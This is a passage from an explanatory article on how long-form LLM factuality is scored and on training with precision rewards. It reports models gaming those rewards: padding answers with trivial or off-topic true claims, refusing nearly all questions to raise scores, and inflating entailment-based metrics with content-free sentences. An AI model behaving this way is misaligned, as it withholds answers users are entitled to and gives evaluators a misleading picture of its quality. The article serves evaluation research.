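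That is an extreme case, and filtering lowered the average score of normal biographies by only 4.4 points. In a small test, one person rated how repetitive and how trivial each of 40 ordinary answers was. The filter had removed a small share of the claims from half the answers and a large share from the other half. The average rating for repetitiveness was 2.80 in the first group and 2.85 in the second, and the average for triviality was 1.50 in the first and 1.70 in the second. Jiang and colleagues say the removals correlate well with the ratings, but with twenty answers per group, differences this small are weak evidence.

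### One specific claim still scores 100%

CORE removes the reward for obvious claims but still rewards short answers. An answer scores best when it gives only the surest claim that isn't completely obvious. For example, the single sentence that survived Mohri and Hashimoto's filter was "Zelma Wilson was an American architect". CORE counts this claim because it is not true of everyone, so the answer scores 1/1.

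The weights determine only which claims count. In the final score, a person's nationality is worth as much as the name of a little-known building they designed, so a model could still pad a biography with safe but only slightly informative facts, such as nationality, profession and century of birth.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* weights each claim in its score by how much information the claim carries. A claim about a person carries more information the fewer people it fits, so "born in London" carries more than "is a person", which carries none. The score is the total information in the edited answer's distinct claims divided by the total for the original. If the original has two distinct claims carrying 4 and 10 units and the edited answer keeps only the smaller one, precision could be 100%, but the score would be 4/14, or 29%. The score measures only information lost in editing,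 so an original that contained almost no information could still score 100%.

### Surprising claims are not always useful

A claim can also be surprising without helping the reader. If someone asks how many planets the solar system has, the length of a day on Venus would probably count as more surprising than the number eight, but it doesn't answer the question.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, weight claims by importance to the question instead. GPT-4o labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important, without considering whether it is true. Their precision score then uses only the vital claims:

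supported vital claims / all vital claims.

They also use a simple warning that is triggered if any vital claim is unsupported.

These measures were tested on answers to 6,733 questions. A language model falsified the most important piece of information in each answer while changing little else. In one answer, the Apache leader Geronimo became a leader of the Sioux. FActScore fell by only about 5–7%. For questions with a single answer, the altered responses had an average of about 22 claims, of which about 4.6 were vital. One false claim among 22 lowers precision by 4.5 points, but if only the vital claims are counted, one false claim lowers it by about 22.

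Wanner and colleagues compared their measures with FActScore, not CORE, so the experiment doesn't show how well CORE's weighting by surprise would have done. CORE is meant to remove padding, while the importance labels are meant to locate the errors that matter most. Importance has to be judged separately for every question, whereas CORE needs one list of background facts per domain.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives a claim more weight the more of their answers include it. This is close to the opposite of weighting by surprise. The claim that Abraham Lincoln was president would get a high weight, while the claim that he held a patent would get a low one or none. CORE would probably give the patent claim the higher weight. Agreement between models seems the better guide to what belongs in a short introduction, but it can give a high weight to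 a mistake that the models share.

### Dependence on entailment models

CORE needs an entailment model to recognise paraphrases, and that model's errors change which claims count. Jiang and colleagues tried three entailment models on Mistral's normal biographies and got scores that correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so the choice of model made little difference for that kind of text.

CORE was harder to apply to medical advice. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) used it to filter claims from two sets of answers to health questions. One set had 300 answers by doctors on Reddit, which a language model had expanded, and the other came from Yahoo! Answers. The filter removed 40% of the claims in the Reddit set and 52% in the Yahoo set. The share of Yahoo answers with no claims rose from 10% to 27%.

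In three answers that Huang and colleagues checked by hand, filtering barely changed the share of valid claims, which was 28 of 39 (72%) before and 19 of 26 (73%) after. The test is somewhat unfair, because most of the invalid claims were incomplete or impossible to verify, and CORE targets neither fault. It did remove the two redundant claims. Huang and colleagues describe the filter as removing duplicate and unfaithful claims, so they may not have used the weighting by surprise.

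A text can also inflate an entailment model's score directly. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested automatic scores for whether a summary agrees with its source. When they added sentences with no factual content, such as "The summary entails information in the document," several scores based on entailment or specially trained models rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as when people had corrected real errors. In one hand-picked example, the score for a claim about the release date of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

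Such sentences hardly affected GPT-4o-mini when it was prompted to judge the summaries directly. But it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored the unsupported summary higher than the supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. Ramprasad and Wallace did not test CORE, but CORE uses similar entailment models, so text written to mislead those models might get past its filter too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE can't guard against every way of inflating a score.

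## Measuring how complete an answer is

CORE stops trivial and repeated claims from raising a score, but an answer that makes one specific, true claim still scores 100%. To give that answer a lower score, a metric has to account for what is missing. A metric can do this by counting supported claims, comparing the answer with a list of expected facts, or using a judge to decide whether the answer addresses the request.

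### Counting supported claims

Counting is the cheapest option because nobody has to work out which facts are missing. Wei and colleagues introduced the usual version, F1@K, in 2024 along with SAFE. K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported,

precision = S/T

recall = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

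The last line is the F-score, or harmonic mean, from the first section. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Three answers show how the score works:

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K for K = 20 | F1@K for K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| B | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| C | 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Answer A has perfect precision but the lowest score, as intended. B scores higher than C at K = 20 but lower at K = 64, with the order switching at about K = 27.

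As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

Until an answer has K supported claims, the break-even chance for adding another claim is therefore half the current score, as for the F-score in the first section. For answer B, a claim with a 36% chance of being supported is worth adding at K = 20, and an 18% chance is enough at K = 64. Once an answer has K supported claims, its recall is 1, so only higher precision can raise the score.

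K also determines how strict a filter should be. For the ten-claim list used earlier (T T T F T T F T T F), keeping three claims gives the highest F1@K when K = 3, keeping six does when K = 5, and keeping nine does when K = 7.

### How VeriScore finds and checks claims

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted F1@K and changed how the claims are found. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three earlier sentences and one later sentence as context. It extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state, and skips advice, opinions and fiction.
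2. A program searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results.
3. A language model labels the claim as supported if the results back every part of it, and as unsupported otherwise.
4. The program calculates F1@K for each answer and averages the scores.

SAFE extracts almost everything as a claim, including "3.2 is a number". It split one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. Three annotators compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

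The search results usually neither support nor contradict an unsupported claim. When annotators checked 320 claims against the results, they found that 55% were supported and fewer than 3% were contradicted. Amatya and colleagues later had two people label 300 claims. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore probably undercounts supported claims, which lowers both precision and recall.

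The score is also sensitive to answer length, by design. Song and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The older version wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 across six kinds of prompt. The newer one wrote about 9 sentences and averaged 43.5, which they attribute to its shorter answers. Users may not have been worse off, however, since Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K penalises brief, to-the-point answers if other models add extra detail.

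### Choosing K

VeriScore sets K separately for each kind of prompt, as the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. With sixteen models, K was 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact (prompts that ask for long factual answers) and 11 for ChatGPT prompts that users had shared.

This makes an answer's score depend on which other models are in the test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the models could move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Recall also compares unlike counts, the number of supported claims in an answer and the median number of all claims, supported or not. About half of the answers have fewer claims than the median, so they can't reach full recall even if every claim in them is true. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which is a lower threshold for full recall.

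Other researchers use a fixed K, such as the 100 used in *FactAlign* (2024). Wei and colleagues used 64 and 178, and *HalluLens* (2025) quotes some of their results. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. At K = 178, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 66.4. Depending on which score they saw, readers could conclude that GPT-4 Turbo's answers were nearly complete or that they left out a great deal.

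*Learning to Reason for Factuality* calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. This is more transparent, but the reader still has to decide how many claims are enough. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests answers to questions about British public services, has a better solution where reference answers exist. It sets K for each question to the number of facts in the official answer, so two supported claims are enough when the official answer contains two facts. It also reports how many more claims the model's answer contains than the official one, because F1@K gives no credit for going beyond K.

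For any K, the score depends on how many supported facts an answer contains, not which ones. The FActScore paper's biography of Mary I never explains how she became queen, but it would get full recall if it contained K other supported facts. Irrelevant facts also count. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies from each model that wrote at length, and a model trained on such a count could learn to add more of them.

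### Checking an answer against expected facts

Comparing an answer with a list of expected facts can show which facts are missing as well as how many. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) take the list from a set of background texts and score an answer by the share of relevant facts in those texts that it covers.

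One study compared three ways to find facts missing from an answer. The simplest gives a language model the question, the source texts and the answer, and asks it to list the covered facts and the missing facts separately. The second turns the texts into questions and checks whether the answer and the texts answer them in the same way. The third splits the texts and the answer into claims and tests pairs of claims for entailment. In a human check of 50 examples, the simplest method's output was fully correct in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the question method and 48% for the entailment method. But the simplest method was more sensitive to the choice of language model and gave less detailed results.

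All the facts on these lists count equally. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, add weights. Their method, importance-aware recall, works as follows:

1. Retrieve documents for the question, from Wikipedia or Google Search.
2. Have a language model extract facts from the documents, and merge duplicates.
3. Have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
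4. Convert each rating to a number from 0 to 1 and add the two numbers, which gives the fact's weight.
5. Have a language model judge which facts the answer states or clearly implies.

The score is

total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all the facts.

Suppose the list has three facts, with ratings of 5 and 5; 3 and 3; and 2 and 1. Their weights are 2, 1 and 0.25. An answer with only the first fact has an unweighted recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 62%. An answer with only the other two has 67% and 38%, so weighting reverses which answer scores higher.

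Jafari and colleagues tested six fairly small or older models on biographies, LongFact and LongForm, a broader set of writing prompts. The unweighted results for two of the models were:

| | GPT-4o-mini, precision | GPT-4o-mini, recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, precision | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 13.3% | 9.1% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| LongFact | 38.6% | 42.6% | 28.6% | 44.4% |
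| LongForm | 33.4% | 7.2% | 24.5% | 8.3% |

On LongFact, Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Even with the extra claims, Gemini's recall was less than two points higher, and its precision was ten points lower. When the researchers weighted facts by importance, they found that models covered the few most important facts better than the full list.

These figures surely understate how good the answers were. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of the same 183 people, about nine in ten claims were correct. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model, but that alone is unlikely to explain a precision of 13%. More likely, the retrieved documents contained too little information, since a biography's list had only about eleven facts on average and a claim counted as supported only if those documents backed it. This would distort recall too, because the list would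 contain only what the search happened to find.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are substantially better at precision than at recall. That holds on LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. The paper doesn't compare the ratings or the final scores with human judgements, so it is unclear whether readers would agree with the weights.

### GAMUT

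In GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, people decide what goes on the final list. For *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,813 questions about photographs, most of which were taken with smart glasses. A typical question covers what a dish is, its main ingredients and how to prepare it.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web and drafted a list of expected content with supporting quotations. It then checked its sources and searched again for anything missing. A general pool of annotators could not improve on these drafts, so a small specialist team at Meta revised them in two rounds. The final lists average about 15 yes-or-no checks per question, made up of 5.9 "answer-critical", 5.8 "valuable" and 3.5 "context" checks.

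The checks can do more than look for a fixed list of facts. If a question asks which dishes use an ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. GAMUT can require at least two dishes from a list of seven as an answer-critical check, then give credit in the "valuable" group for each dish. About 86% of the questions have a flexible list like this. Where order matters, as in the history of an invention, a separate check tests whether the steps are in sequence.

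A language model judges whether the answer meets, partly meets, misses or contradicts each check. If M, P, N and C are the numbers of checks with these four verdicts, the score for each importance group is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + N + 2C).

The overall score is a weighted average of the three groups, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer that covers all the critical content and nothing else therefore scores 60%.

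Suppose an answer meets four of six critical checks and misses two, for a group score of 0.67. If the model guesses at one of the missing points, a correct guess raises the score to 0.83 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.29. Guessing raises the expected score only if the model is at least 70% sure. This threshold is close to the 67% for the additive score from the first section with c = 2. But the group score penalizes only errors that contradict something on the list, so other false claims don't lower it.

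The study tested fourteen models, the newest from 2026. These are the results for four of them:

| | Score with photograph | Score with subject named in the question | Checks missed, with photograph | Checks contradicted, with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 73.7% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 59.9% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
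| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 47.2% | 39.8% | 8.7% |

Scores rise when the question names the object in the photograph, because part of the difficulty is recognising it. Most of the remaining loss comes from omissions. Gemini missed seven times as many checks as it contradicted, and Claude missed fifteen times as many. Claude contradicted fewer checks than Gemini but scored lower because it left out more, which a precision score would not have measured.

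Three language models judged all the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking, with scores within two points of each other, while Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher. The researchers conclude that the choice of judge hardly affects the ranking, but they don't report how closely the judges agree with human graders. Agreement between judges also doesn't show that the lists are unbiased. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the questions and the lists, and it also came first. It may be the best of the fourteen models, or the lists may have favored its answers even after the human revision.

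*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does compare an automatic judge with human raters on FACTS Multimodal, another benchmark of questions about images, from Google. Annotators listed the essential facts for each question, then the judge and the raters estimated what share of those facts each answer covered. The rank correlation between their estimates was 0.64, where 1 would mean they ranked the answers in the same order. That is good enough to compare models over hundreds of questions, but not to trust the judge's verdict on a single answer.

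### Gaps in the list, and who decides what matters

If the list of facts used for scoring is incomplete, a less complete answer can score higher than a more complete one. Suppose a full answer needs ten facts, but the list contains only six of them. An answer with exactly those six scores 100%, while an answer with eight of the ten, including four from the list, scores 67%.

People miss facts when they write reference lists, just as search engines do. *VeriFact* (2025) therefore has GPT-4o look for facts missing from the human-written list. This makes omissions less likely but adds another model whose errors can affect the score. Lists can also include false claims. Dejl and colleagues warn that if the background texts contain misinformation, a model will lose points for leaving it out.

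Flexible lists like GAMUT's reduce the harm, since an answer can satisfy the check with any of several facts. But a correct dish that isn't on the list still gets no credit.

Importance is harder to settle than completeness because it depends on who is asking. In one FACTS Multimodal example, the user requests a detailed description of a photograph of a mural. The annotators marked the white brick wall as essential and the artist's name as non-essential. Someone describing the picture to a blind friend might agree with those labels, but an art student probably wouldn't.

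Automatic ratings have the same problem because they depend on the instructions given to the model. Jafari and colleagues prompt the model to extract as many facts as possible, but also to choose facts that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic". A list made this way could include a person's odd hobby and omit their profession, which the later ratings can't restore even if they give the hobby a low weight.

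Clinicians are the obvious people to decide how much each fact in a medical answer should count, as in K-QA. General questions have no such authority, but a benchmark's developer could at least report how much the ranking of models changes under different weights. If two reasonable sets of weights rank the models differently, the benchmark has not shown which model is better.

### Disqualifying answers that ignore the request

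Writing a list for every question takes a lot of work. An eligibility check needs no list because it only determines whether the answer deals with the request, much like sufficient correctness does. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 1,719 prompts that uses such a check. Each prompt has a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, and the longest has 32,000.

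As with the all-true rate, an answer counts as accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so vague answers have an advantage. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this, but the user already knew it.

The check works in three steps:

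1. Three language models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original version) each list the instructions in the request, including implied ones, and rank them by importance.
2. Each model compares the answer with a baseline answer and decides whether it has no issues, minor issues or major issues in following the instructions.
3. If all three find major issues, the answer is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.

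The effect on the scores was small:

| | Score before the check | Score after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the reduction as 1% to 5%, although the average scores of the nine models fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The top two models swapped ranks, but the gap between them was well within the margin of error both before and after. The drop also understates how many answers were ineligible, because an answer that had already failed for an unsupported claim could not lower the score again. This may be why the lowest-scoring models had the smallest drops.

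A small drop could mean that few answers avoided the question or that the judges missed most of those that did. The researchers tested the judges on 450 answers with known labels. They don't state which label their error rates treat as positive, but only one reading seems to fit the small drops. On that reading, Claude caught 37% of the ineligible answers, Gemini 26% and GPT-4o 19%. An answer is disqualified only if all three judges agree, so the combined check can't catch more than 19% of the ineligible ones. The researchers chose this rule so that the benchmark would focus on grounding and remove only the worst answers. It keeps one mistaken judge from disqualifying a good answer, but it probably lets most evasive answers through.

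Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (December 2025) combines FACTS Grounding with FACTS Multimodal and two sets of short factual questions. Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, holds the private prompts and runs the leaderboard. The new version of the grounding test, Grounding v2, uses the same prompts and still counts ineligible answers as inaccurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 now judge both grounding and eligibility.

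When the new version launched, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score, 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because the judges and their instructions changed. Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges' grounding decisions against human ratings but report no such test for eligibility decisions. They also report only the final scores, so the effect of the eligibility check on newer models is unknown.

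### Empty, vague and padded answers

The approaches treat the three kinds of uninformative answer differently:

| | Empty answer | Vague answer | Answer padded with true but trivial claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1@K | 0 | can score 1 if it has enough claims | can score 1 |
| Importance-aware recall | 0 | low, unless the listed facts are vague too | no gain or loss |
| GAMUT | 0 | up to 50% if every check is partly met | no gain or loss |
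| FACTS Grounding | fails if all judges notice | fails if all judges notice | passes if it also answers the request |

Every approach can penalize an empty answer, which is an improvement on the all-true rate. The result still depends on whether the average includes such answers. Amatya and colleagues give answers without claims a precision of 0. One model usually replied with a single word, and excluding its answers without claims would have raised its precision on general questions from 10% to 78%.

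F1@K is the easiest measure to score well on with an uninformative answer. Answer A in the first example scored 0.10 at K = 20 with its one claim, but would score 1 if nineteen trivial but verifiable claims were added. Answer B's score would rise from 0.70 to 1 if its twenty claims were made vague enough to all be true. A filter like CORE could remove the trivial claims before the count, but it would keep many of the vague ones.

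Checking answers against expected facts is a better defence against both tricks, since "was born" does not cover a date of birth. GAMUT is a partial exception because it gives half marks for answers that are right but imprecise, such as a plant's genus when the expected fact is the species. An answer this vague on every check would score 50%, more than GPT-5.4 scored with the photographs. Neither GAMUT nor recall penalises length, so a reader could have to search through pages of padding for the expected facts.

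FACTS Grounding has the opposite bias and, like the all-true rate, favours short answers, so the safest answer is the shortest one the judges will accept.

These differences affect how a filter scores. A filter can't raise recall, so it always looks harmful or useless when judged by recall alone. It can raise a GAMUT score, because a contradiction lowers that score more than an omission does. In the example with six critical checks, deleting the wrong guess would raise the score from 0.29 back to 0.67. A filter can also raise a FACTS Grounding score by deleting the last unsupported claim from an eligible answer. But if the judges miss four out of five evasive answers, a filter could also delete most of the useful content and still raise the score.

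## Training models on precision rewards

A developer can loosen a filter that deletes too much, because filtering doesn't change the model. Training on the same precision score does change what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Only the reward determines which answers are favored, so qualities it doesn't measure can get worse without anyone noticing. Precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader or whether it addresses the question.

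### A reward with three parts

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward meant to cover these gaps. For an answer with T claims, of which S are supported, it is

S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0).

The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. A badly formatted answer gets −1 instead.

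The precision term adds 1 to its denominator, as the first section did for the ten-claim list. For an answer with T claims and precision P, the term equals P × T/(1 + T), so the longer of two equally precise answers scores higher. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50, and nine out of nine score 0.90. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value if the claim's chance of being supported is above the term's current value. That threshold is 50% for the one-claim answer and 90% for the nine-claim answer.

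If a model has an unlimited supply of claims that are each 95% likely to be supported, writing more than one doesn't raise its expected reward under plain precision. With the extra 1 in the denominator, each additional claim raises the expected reward, but by less each time. Going from one claim to two adds about 0.16, and going from 40 to 41 adds about 0.0006.

The detail term still gives some reward for adding supported claims to long answers. Doubling the number of supported claims raises the reward by about 0.007 if λ is 0.01 and by about 0.07 if λ is 0.1. If μ is 0.1, winning the judge's preference raises the reward as much as a gain of ten percentage points in precision.

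Scoring had to be fast because training needs a reward for every answer the model generates. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and the Meta researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They used the original Llama model as the judge during training and GPT-4o in the final tests, which covered six sets of prompts.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
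|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision term alone raised precision by 24.7 points. It didn't make the answers less detailed, perhaps because of the extra 1, but GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the detail term produced the model that looks best on the two factual measures together, with the highest precision and nearly the most supported claims, but it also had the lowest preference rate in the table.

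In an early experiment, a model's answers drifted off the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Facts about a broad subject are more numerous and easier to get right than facts about one lawyer.

Adding the relevance term to the precision term fixed most of this. Precision was still 23.1 points above the original model's, the answers had 23% more supported claims, and GPT-4o preferred them 54.4% of the time. The researchers chose this version as their main model, so their final reward has no separate detail term. With all three terms and the heavier detail weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but the preference rate fell to 45.7%.

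The researchers also tried training on pairs of answers collected in advance, in which the more precise answer counted as the better one. Because precise answers tend to be shorter, they used only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 10%. The resulting model's precision was 67.8%, nearly the same as the main model's, and it made slightly more supported claims than the original. But GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time, so controlling length evidently does little for relevance.

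All these numbers come from automatic judges, and the paper has no human evaluation. A preference rate of 54.4% is only a small improvement over the original model.

### Five methods on one benchmark

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an independent test of this method, which they call FactGRPO, and four others. FLAME and FactAlign learn from answers that a program has scored in advance. KnowRL and FAITH learn from short questions with known answers, and their rewards give credit for some refusals. The original papers used different models and tests, so the researchers retrained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and scored them in the same way. These are the results for 490 biographies, with recall measured against K = 20 supported claims:

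| | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.472 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.436 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.468 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.440 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.466 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.019 |

FAITH has the highest precision because its biographies average only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. It has the lowest F1@K, the combined score from the previous section, at about 0.04. The reward is probably not the main cause of the short answers, because they were already three words long after the preliminary stage, in which the model copies short reference answers.

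FAITH is also the model from the previous section whose precision on Alpaca-Fact, a set of general factual requests, rises from 0.101 to 0.781 when the average excludes answers without claims. The two figures imply that only about 13% of its answers contained any claim, so the 0.781 is an average over roughly 32 of the 248 answers.

Short questions show a similar effect. Out of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the counts were approximately:

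| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% |

FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 0.181 to 0.215 without getting more questions right. It declined 39 more questions, nearly all of which it would have answered incorrectly. A reader who saw only the 0.215 might think the model had learned more facts, when it had become more cautious. That caution still benefits users. Under the additive score from the first section, with a penalty of 1, FLAME scores −85, compared with −120 for the untrained model. FactGRPO falls to −482, although it has the best F-score of the four.

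No method clearly beat the untrained model. Apart from FAITH's few-word answers, the only statistically significant gain was FactGRPO's on biographies, where F1@K rose by 0.017 when the researchers excluded irrelevant claims. When they added one more model to the pool that determines K, K rose from 20 to 23 and the gain was no longer significant.

The test can't show that the methods fail at full scale. Amatya and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained small add-on modules instead of the whole network, and ran each method once. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number. Its precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, while the number of supported claims fell slightly. The researchers limit this result to the shortened training and don't treat it as a judgment of the method.

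They did retrain FLAME at its original size, 70 billion parameters. It was 2.6 points more precise on biographies than a model with ordinary training, which supports the original paper's main claim. The paper had also reported that FLAME's training did not reduce helpfulness, with judges preferring its answers 51.2% of the time. In the new test, judges preferred them only 37.7% of the time. The original reward models were not available, so the retraining used substitutes, which may explain part of the difference.

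### True claims about something else

FactGRPO's drift away from the question also appeared in the reproduction. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version answered that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. A request about a humorist called Shaolin produced a history of the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84, and a request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

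These examples come from a first run without the relevance term. The researchers repeated the training with it and found no measurable benefit. The term can add at most 0.1, so an off-topic answer with a precision term of 0.93 still beats a relevant answer that the judge prefers but whose precision term is 0.80. In both runs, the average reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims in an answer.

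It is less clear that training made the problem worse. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by about four points and the untrained model's by about seven. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO's precision dropped more, by about 15 points compared with 13 for the untrained model. The reward permits padding with irrelevant facts, but 400 steps may have been too few for the model to learn to do this much.

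The true drops are probably smaller for every model. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and when two people checked a sample, they agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

### Learning to refuse

A stricter reward pushes a model further towards saying nothing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used the all-true rate as a training signal, giving a long answer 1 if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for poor formatting and thin content.

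One version of this training raised the share of fully supported biographies by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 5% to 44%. The average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 5.2. The trained model refused about 30% of the biography requests, and a refusal counts as fully supported. If the 44% includes all those refusals, only about 14 points came from actual biographies, or about one in five of those it wrote. This estimate is rough because the paper gives only an approximate refusal rate for the trained models.

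Wang and colleagues tried two ways of making the answers more informative. The first rewarded the model when a judge rated its answer more informative than the original model's. This hardly changed the number of claims, possibly because the judge penalized errors in the original answers. The second rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original model. This made the answers more informative but gave the lowest accuracy of the rewards they compared.

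They also found that models learn to be cautious faster than they learn new facts. On TriviaQA, one model's rate of wrong answers dropped steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely changed until later. A model can use the single habit of refusing on every hard question, but it has to learn each new fact separately.

A reward can also give points for refusals directly. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. An answer with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two thirds. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model refusing 97% to 100% of questions. In a fifth, which combined the paper's preliminary stage with its lower learning rate, the model refused only 0.2%. Its average reward was about −0.64, so it seems to have avoided the collapse because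 it failed to learn that refusing was the easiest way to earn points.

The originally released KnowRL model shows how refusals can raise a published score. In the reproduction, its accuracy on SimpleQA, excluding refusals, rose from 2.00% to 5.71%. Its refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500 questions.

Setting the rewards more carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. The additive score rewards a model appropriately if it can already estimate its chance of being correct, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on this score can still teach a model to refuse questions it could answer.

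Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, so the model should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. It has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Answering earns 0.5 on average on the easy half and −2.5 on the hard half, or −1 overall. Ideally the model would learn to refuse only the hard half. But what it learns about answering one question carries over to others, and since answering loses points overall, early training makes it less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones.

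The model can then get stuck. If σ is the probability of answering a question and q the chance of being right, the push on the model's tendency to answer is proportional to

σ(1 − σ) × (q − λ(1 − q) − pull back towards the original model),

where λ is now the penalty for a wrong answer. The last part comes from a term that developers commonly add to stop a model drifting too far during training. When σ is 1%, the factor in front is about 25 times smaller than when σ is 50%, so both the reward for answering easy questions and the pull back towards the original model fade together. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from −1 towards 0, which looks like progress on a chart.

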